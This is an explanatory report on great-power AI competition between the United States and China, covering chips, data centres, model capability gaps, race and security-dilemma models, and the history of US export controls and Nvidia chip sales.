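# How great-power AI competition shapes national AI strategies and military doctrine

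## What is the AI rivalry between great powers, and who leads it?

The AI rivalry between great powers is the competition among the strongest states to build, control and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China dominate it. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal calls the AI world "bipolar", noting that in 2024 the United States had forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three. Russia competes mainly through its military use of AI, and hardly at all in building leading models.

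Politicians and journalists usually call this competition an AI race. Strictly speaking, in a race each side speeds up its AI development because it fears the other will get ahead, and scholars dispute whether the United States and China are in one. Even without a foreign rival, companies would build AI because customers pay for it, and governments would want it for their hospitals and tax offices. The subject is hard to study largely because these motives are difficult to separate from the effect of the rivalry.

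Rivalry can affect national AI strategies, military doctrine and weapons programmes. A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and controlling AI. China's State Council issued one in 2017, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Military doctrine is narrower and sets out the principles by which armed forces expect to fight. One example is "intelligentized warfare", the Chinese military's term for war organised around AI. A weapons programme buys or builds particular equipment. The US Department of Defense announced one called Replicator in 2023, to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. A government can cancel a programme in one budget without changing its doctrine, so evidence that a rival prompted a drone purchase does not show that it also changed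 how an army plans to fight.

### The AI stack, layer by layer

An AI service depends on a series of layers that engineers call the AI stack. Electricity powers chips, data centres house the chips, developers use the data centres to train and run models, and applications use the models. The lower layers provide compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. The relative positions of the two leading powers differ considerably from layer to layer.

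China's clearest strength is its power supply. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help the country narrow the AI gap. In a June paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition among the tightening constraints on US projects, and calls the American lead in computing "fragile" partly for that reason.

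Power is of limited use without good chips, and the United States is far ahead in chips. AI chips are specialised processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. China's main designer, Huawei, relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make its chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two designers by multiplying the number of chips each produces by the performance of each chip. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei's total output of compute is therefore about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

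Export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, explain part of this. The most relevant American controls cover advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. SMIC cannot freely buy the lithography machines that print the densest circuits, so Huawei has to improve performance by making bigger chips, stacking layers of circuitry, and wiring thousands of weaker chips into one system. Somala and Bye expect these methods to help, but still expect Huawei to be about four years behind in 2030. Their forecast assumes that the controls last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, treats that as an open question, since Washington could either bargain over the controls or enforce them more strictly.

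Comparing two companies overstates the gap between the two countries, because China also has foreign chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, count chips by where they end up and report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The American share is growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, who adds that China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but gets much less computing power from them because they are weaker models. These estimates rest largely on customs records, so a chip smuggled into China through a third country could easily be counted in the wrong place.

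The United States also leads China in very large AI data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted more than sixty such sites in operation or under construction in July, of which China had three. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of one of the Chinese sites, a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling units visible in satellite photographs to estimate how much electricity the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales at the time to work out which chips probably filled the racks. They estimated that the campus had computing power equal to 81,000 H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and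 the highest is roughly an eighth.

Most of the money behind the American lead is private. Segal reports that Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Chinese firms invest less. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings, another US think tank.

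The United States and China are only months apart in AI models, a smaller gap than in the data centres that run them. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers set by training it on data. The strongest American models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's own service. China's best-known developers instead release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

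### Why a gap "in months" is a slippery number

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent general measure, based on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

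The 93-day figure depends heavily on the date chosen. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's paid service on October 23, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded at the time, and the gap was then 52 days. Between releases the gap grows by a day every day, then drops when the next model arrives, so a headline writer can make the same model, with the same score, look closer or further behind by choosing the date.

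The size of the lead depends just as much on the test. Artificial Analysis, which scores new releases, gave Kimi 55, above three leading American models at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Results on cybersecurity are less favorable. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that the best open-weight model for this work, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects further results, including an average gap of four months on general capability in the first part of 2026 and about seven months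 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

The smaller estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, either deliberately or by letting the questions slip into its training data. Old tests are also less useful for comparing models once every good model scores near the top. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares models era by era, using the tests that mattered at the time.

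Outsiders cannot determine the gap exactly because companies may have unreleased models. Raschka measures the gap from the date the public can use a closed model, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a US company had been running a model as good as Fable 5.1 internally for three months before the release, the gap on December 3 would be about six months instead of three. Chinese companies may also hold models back, which would shorten the gap. Comparing open with closed models is also not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, as Ergo shows.

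With so much room for choice, published estimates of the gap vary widely. In July 2026, Shen (2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*) reported analysts' view that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap to "weeks"; Raschka's method puts K3 95 days behind at its release. By late November, Ahmed (2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) wrote of a gap of up to nine months. The public evidence suggests that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about three months on general tests and perhaps half a year on harder or more specialised ones. Officials can cite credible estimates to argue for either urgency or calm.

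### What would count as winning?

Even if the gap between the two countries were known to the day, whether it mattered would depend on what they are competing for. People who speak of "winning" mean at least four different things.

Some define leading as reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. On this view, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Segal describes the reasoning that if advanced models can help develop their successors, the leader improves faster than the followers, who may then never catch up. In the extreme case, the leader gains what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals. The United States is ahead by this measure, with the best released models and about seven times the compute. But the argument depends on each improvement speeding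 up the next. If progress is fast but steady, a country three months behind gets the same abilities three months later.

Others define leadership as spreading one's technology most widely, and by that measure the lead is split. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). American companies supply the better chips and much of the cloud computing, but the best model available to download and run independently is Chinese. Chinese models are also drastically cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by Mozilla. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models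 a platform from which to spread. A chip sale that benefits Nvidia may therefore hurt OpenAI by helping its Chinese competitors.

A third meaning is adopting AI fastest at home, in factories, offices and public services. No country clearly leads, because there is no agreed measure. A survey of office workers who use chatbots could rank the countries differently from a count of automated warehouses. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the American advantage in total computing capacity would matter for economic transformation even if Chinese models drew level on tests, since a country needs chips to run a model for millions of users as well as to train it. RAND expected Chinese models to draw level during 2025. By Epoch AI's figures they did not quite do so, but the argument about capacity does not depend on that forecast.

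Military advantage is the hardest to judge, because armed forces do not publish test scores for their targeting software and a country's success with chatbots is weak evidence that its AI weapons work well. The United States has the more visible record of use. Segal notes that Anthropic's Claude supported American operations in Iran, even while the Pentagon was in open dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. China has spent a decade on "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technology such as AI quickly from civilian firms to its armed forces. How well the resulting systems would perform in a war is unknown, and the Chinese government probably does not know either.

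### A technology race that may contain an arms race

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, like electricity. A nuclear warhead has one function and one kind of buyer, whereas the same chips can train a translation service or a system that picks out tanks in drone footage, and most buyers want them for civilian uses. Many commentators still speak of an AI arms race, like the nuclear build-up of the Cold War, because of the military stakes.

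The difference between AI competition and an arms race affects how one explains policy. In an arms race, the obvious reason for one side to build a new missile is that the other side has built one. With AI, a country may gain a new data centre because of a foreign threat, a commercial opportunity or both, and the scale of private spending in the United States suggests that companies would have built many of them anyway. Restrictions on AI also have wider effects than arms limits. A limit on warheads affects only a rival's arsenal, whereas export controls on AI chips affect its hospitals and online shops as well as its army, so they look to the rival like an attempt to hold back its whole economy.

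Scholars therefore prefer "technology race", and some compare AI competition to contests other than the nuclear arms race. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, combine the fears of an arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race, in which coming first brings a large reward. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending money on safety can raise the risk because it encourages a developer to release an immature system sooner. Barnhart compares AI competition to the race to the Moon, which the superpowers ran partly for prestige.

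Even "race" may overstate the rivalry. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discuss how differently the two countries approach AI, and countries with different aims are not necessarily racing toward the same goal. The scholars who reject "arms race" as a name for the whole competition still accept that it could include a real arms race in military AI, where each side's new systems give the other a direct reason to build its own.

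## How can a rival's AI change what a government does?

A government may respond to a rival's AI because it feels threatened, because it believes that whoever builds very powerful AI first will dominate everyone else, or because it wants to copy something that worked. Companies, agencies and politicians at home may also use the rival to win policies they already wanted. The rival may have had little influence on these policies, even if their supporters always cite it.

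### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how fear alone can produce competition. No world government enforces promises between states, so each state has to protect itself, and much of what protects one state threatens others, a problem known as the security dilemma. If a country enlarges its army purely for defence, its neighbour cannot be sure of the country's intentions, still less of what its next leaders will want, so the neighbour arms too. The first country knows it meant no harm and assumes its neighbour knows this too, so it takes the response as a sign of aggression. Although neither wanted a fight, both end up with more weapons and less security.

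Officials responding to a rival can overlook the option of leaving things alone. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would.

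The security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. AI makes intentions especially hard to read because, as Kot (2025) points out in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, foreign observers must work out whether a technology is military before they can ask whether it is for attack. Their judgement also depends on which country has the technology. Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips, for example, troubles the United States less than China's technological rise does. Kot argues that the Chinese government's power over companies and its policy of military-civil fusion make it hard for outsiders to tell which firms will pass technology to the army. But perception also plays a part, since some scholars find that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence even more deeply than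 China does.

If there is a security dilemma over chips, American export controls should push China to make its own, and China's progress should then alarm Washington further. Brookings does describe China as trying to bring nearly every major part of the chip supply chain home in the face of the controls. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, 63% of responses, weighted by confidence, agreed that the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the chip industry over ten years, and 4% disagreed. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* rejects the argument that the controls drive Chinese self-sufficiency, because Beijing's strategy is to build its own industry while keeping access to high-end American chips. On that view, China would be building its own industry with or without the controls.

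### Belief in a decisive lead

A strong country can often safely wait to see what its rival does. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that letting the Soviet Union get the bomb first would almost certainly be catastrophic.

People who believe AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage see falling behind as the worst possible loss. A government that shares their view will speed up as soon as it suspects its rival is racing, rather than wait for proof, which gives the rival a reason to speed up as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the mere possibility of such an advantage could set off an intense arms race. Governments can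 easily become suspicious because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side is likely to form its own view of who is ahead.

The belief can have this effect even if it is false. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. They also cite scholars who expect spies to erase any advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI has no clear finish line and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A believer could reply that four years is a long time if AI is improving itself, so the disagreement is about how fast a lead would grow. Some governments have acted without settling that question. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the American chip controls of October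 2022 to the fear that China might reach AGI first.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how such a race affects safety. In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

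A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI instead, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff is then almost *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking therefore pays when

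*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply *s* > *D*/*e*.

If *D*/*e* is less than 1, the leader has to lower its safety to *D*/*e* to keep its place. Otherwise, it can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues state the same rule as *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. A leader that chose a safety level of 0.8 would lose to a rival that chose just under 0.5. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could win only by abandoning every precaution and would gain nothing by it. The chance of disaster is then 0.7. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can stop at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.4. If enmity is 1 but the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 0.9. A rival that narrows the gap therefore makes the leader more reckless, even if it never gets in front.

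The paper also averages the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know. A team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has more reason to take risks. Teams that know nothing also cut safety when there are enough of them, hence the 60% for five teams, but the paper finds that their race is still safer than one between better-informed teams. However, when *μ* and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is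 high, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut safety.

The finding about information need not conflict with Jervis's view that inspections can ease a security dilemma. He has in mind states that would cooperate if they could check that the other side was cooperating too. The teams in the model have no agreement to check, and they learn only how strong their competitors are.

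### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's grim results depend on the assumptions that the winner takes everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level once, with no chance to pause, watch the others or strike a deal. At full enmity, losing is also as bad as a disaster. A government that thought a disaster far worse than coming second would have low enmity in the model's terms, and would take fewer risks.

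Recent models change these assumptions and reach different answers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker one. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus the rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", and both countries cut safety work to the minimum. This result largely follows from the formula, which includes no penalty for a disaster and so leaves the countries no reason to be careful.

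Two models suggest that a race to the bottom is possible but far from inevitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and a moratorium. It assumes that the states are uncertain who would win and that a winner who raced has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Under these assumptions, self-interest alone can lead states to choose the moratorium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Tied firms both pause if their AI is only a little ahead of the safety research, and race if it is far ahead. But under a further condition on how the firms discount the future, racing forever can be the only equilibrium.

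*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also offers some evidence of how people behave in a race like this. In the experiment, 338 participants played in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate reward, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

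Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, though this effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The experiment supports the idea that competitors respond to each other's conduct. It is weaker evidence about disasters that hit everyone, because the setback fell only on the player who took the risk.

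### Copying a successful rival

Governments also adopt their own versions of policies that they believe helped another country succeed. They can do this without fearing the other country, which may even be an ally. Kot reports that China has modelled export-control lists on American ones. Its "Watch List" resembles the American Unverified List, which names foreign buyers whose good faith US officials could not confirm. Since the late 1990s, China has also seen the American defence industry as both a threat and a model.

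As that example suggests, imitation is hard to separate from a security dilemma. American export lists hurt Chinese companies, so China had a reason to retaliate as well as an example to follow. Its close copy of the American rules suggests that officials had studied them and thought they worked, since a government that only wanted to retaliate could have used tariffs or a boycott. The officials may have been wrong, because a rival's success may come from its engineers or investors rather than from its published plans, which are easy to copy.

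### Using the rival at home

Sometimes the rival is mainly an argument for something a company or an armed service wants, such as looser rules or a bigger budget. The company or service says its request is necessary to beat the rival, and officials who would otherwise have refused agree to avoid looking weak. The rival then becomes the official reason for the policy. Jervis noted in 1978 that cooperation is harder when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China a "critical asset" for American AI firms, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples of politicians and executives invoking foreign rivals.

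People can also use the same rival to justify opposite policies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Anthropic's chief executive has called for tighter export controls to keep China from getting ahead, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business. Something other than competition with China must therefore help decide whether chip sales are banned.

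Still, a company that profits from an argument can also sincerely believe it. Kot says the evidence that profit-seeking companies drive states into AI competition is anecdotal so far, and adds that lobbying may simply be how a government learns of a real foreign threat.

### A map of the loops

These mechanisms overlap and feed back into each other. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) try to map the connections in a causal-loop diagram, in which arrows show how a change in one variable affects the next. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Their model covers three scales: cabinets of AI servers, with their chips, electricity and water; the data centres that house them; and the nation's total computing power, which it divides between training AI models and running them. The diagram also includes skilled workers, training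 data and technology from abroad.

A reinforcing loop is a chain of effects that strengthens its own starting point. One such loop in the model does not require a rival. Growing use of AI creates shortages of chips, power and water, which prompt investment in new capacity, and that capacity allows further growth. If the capacity arrives too late, the shortages suppress demand and growth levels out. Each input has its own delay, so a country with plenty of chips may still be waiting for the electricity to run them.

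Another feedback loop is an arms race. When an adversary gains AI power, a nation feels threatened and puts more workers, electricity and water into its own AI, and the adversary responds in the same way. Each side can also try to damage the other's inputs. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as an example.

A diagram like this can help planners spot bottlenecks and effects they might otherwise miss, but it has no numbers, so it doesn't show how strong the loops are. Suppose one country adds 10 units of computing power, and each side then responds to the other's increase with one half as large. The additions shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and total only 20 units. If each response is instead a fifth larger than the increase before it, the additions keep growing until some resource runs out. The diagram has the same arrows in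 both cases. It also includes both a commercial and a strategic explanation for a new data centre, but without numbers it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The model also cannot show that AI leads to strategic competition, because Clancy and Naugle assume this from the start. Their growth curves are hypotheses, and they plan to run a numerical simulation next. Their measure of sovereignty can also rise when a country loses computing power. It is based partly on the share of a nation's computing power that the nation controls, so a country that controls 4 units out of 10 scores 0.4 on that part. If foreign suppliers cut off the other 6, that score rises to 1 even though the country's total computing power has fallen from 10 units to 4.

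### Three tests of whether rivalry caused a policy

Timing is the easiest thing to check, since a government cannot respond to an event that has not yet happened. Transformer describes how President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right. R1 may have helped to defend the decision, but it can hardly have caused it. Timing is less helpful when governments act on what they expect a rival to do. The chip controls of October 2022 came a month before ChatGPT, so the chatbot boom cannot have caused them, although fear of future Chinese AI could have.

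A second test compares officials' public reasons with their private ones. If they talk about China on television and about jobs or donors in meetings, the rival is probably a pretext. Transformer reports evidence on both sides. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, which suggests that the officials believed what they said in public. Internal papers like the railway memorandum of 1903 are better evidence, because background talks with journalists are only half private. Outsiders have few internal papers or background talks from China.

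The third test is whether states without the same rival adopted the same policy. Kot cites a count by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, of more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives in 69 countries. Few of those countries are competing with the United States or China for the lead in AI, so the existence of a national AI strategy is poor evidence of rivalry. The comparison is more informative for unusual measures, such as a ban on selling chips to one country. But governments also watch each other. If a small country wrote its strategy because the United States and China had written theirs, that strategy is not evidence of what governments would have done without the rivalry.

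## How has competition with China shaped United States AI policy?

American officials have cited China to justify most of their major AI decisions since 2017, but those decisions have conflicted. The Biden administration tried to keep advanced chips out of China. The second Trump administration licensed their sale there and argued that this, too, would keep the United States ahead. Competition with China is therefore a much better explanation for why Washington treats chips as a security matter than for how many it lets China buy.

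### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

The American debate grew quickly after China published its national AI plan in 2017. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) notes that AI's economic and military value made China's interest easy to understand, but that some Americans saw the plan as the start of a new technological contest. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS used a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* to describe that contest as at least as consequential as the space race.

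The US government was already turning against China for other reasons, which made it receptive to fears about Chinese AI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that the 2017 National Security Strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat, and that President Trump imposed tariffs over trade imbalances and stolen intellectual property.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking tools. Several commissioners came from companies that stood to gain from the spending. The advice on exports is harder to attribute to self-interest, because controls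 reduce American companies' sales. However, those losses would fall on toolmakers rather than on the software and cloud firms whose executives sat on the commission.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, required licences to sell China advanced AI chips, the tools for making them and related technical support. According to Steinfeld's *Chips, China, and Choke Points* (2025), the controls were meant to slow China's progress in AI, quantum computing and other technology relevant to advanced weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called export controls "a new strategic asset" that could, over time, degrade adversaries' abilities on the battlefield (*Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). Transformer, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, attributes the key work on the controls to a few officials whose careers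 had overlapped at a Washington research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the National Security Commission on AI.

China was both the target of the controls and the reason for them. The CHIPS and Science Act, passed two months earlier to subsidise American chip factories, had other causes as well. The pandemic had disrupted supply chains, and Phenomenal World argues that after Biden's social programmes failed in Congress, he found that rivalry with China could still win support for public spending.

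### From a "Manhattan Project" to the AI Action Plan

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some Biden administration officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive soon and suddenly, and give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this reasoning furthest. In its 2024 annual report, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The recommendation was not binding, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI development still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

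In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended chip licensing to most of the world. Its "diffusion rule" sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other states under American arms embargoes remained barred. China was again the main reason, since Chinese companies that could not buy chips directly might get them through a third country. But the caps also restricted countries such as India and Switzerland, which were not the threat. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, saying it stifled American innovation and insulted friendly governments.

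The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on its cover, opens by describing a race for global dominance. At home, it aims to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, discourage states from passing their own AI laws and have the government buy more AI. It also promotes American AI abroad. AI companies would want quick permits and few state laws even if China had no AI industry, and they had asked for much of what the plan contains. The publication Transformer counted more than thirty mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the plan, which cited competition with China as a reason for measures including new data centres and looser copyright rules on training data.

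### Deny China compute, or sell it American chips?

The two administrations responded to the same rivalry with different strategies. Supporters of denial want to keep chips from China because advanced AI needs enormous compute and China cannot yet make enough chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, below even the roughly 210,000 that Somala and Bye's figures imply. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have named limited chip access as their major constraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that selling AI chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

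Supporters of dependence want as much of the world as possible, including China, to build on American technology. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on the American technology stack, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. This camp still accepts some limits. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, said at the same Axios event that the government should control the most advanced chips but let companies spread the rest of the American stack abroad.

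The two camps disagree partly about how soon AGI will come. If it is two years away, a chip shortage before then could decide who builds it, and any habits that Chinese programmers form in the meantime matter little. If it is decades away or will never arrive suddenly, China has time to build a chip industry, and what matters is whose products the world buys until then. Several of Trump's advisers hold the second view. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

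They also draw opposite lessons from DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. Phenomenal World argues that the case is a problem for those who support denying China chips, because either DeepSeek obeyed the controls and still did well, or it obtained banned chips, as a House committee concluded, and the controls failed to stop it.

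Chip controls can slow a rival without stopping it. At a Johns Hopkins debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was chip bans and had never been money. DeepSeek's R1 shows that a company short of chips can still build a very good model. The controls were meant to make such models worse or delay them, but it is unknown how much better or earlier R1 would have been with more chips.

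Reliance on American chips gives the United States leverage only if it might one day cut off the supply, but buyers who expect a cutoff have a strong reason to find another supplier first.

### The Nvidia sales

Sales of Nvidia's chips to China have tested both strategies. The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links to China. BIS extended the rules to those versions a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The H20 was far worse than Nvidia's best chips at training models but very good at running them.

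The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the halt left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for its inventory. Former security officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

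Chinese AI had not become less threatening between April and July, so fear of it cannot explain the change. Phenomenal World credits personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who persuaded Trump that America gained if China depended on American chips. NUS BizBeat's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang became a US-China middleman and changed everything* adds that China's restrictions on rare earths, minerals that chipmakers and many other industries need, probably made Trump easier to persuade. The administration also planned to take 15% of the revenue, which may have influenced the decision. The rare-earth explanation still involves rivalry with China, but over trade, with chips as something the United States could offer in a bargain.

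China then blocked the plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark caused great offence in China, where people remember the British opium trade. Officials told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

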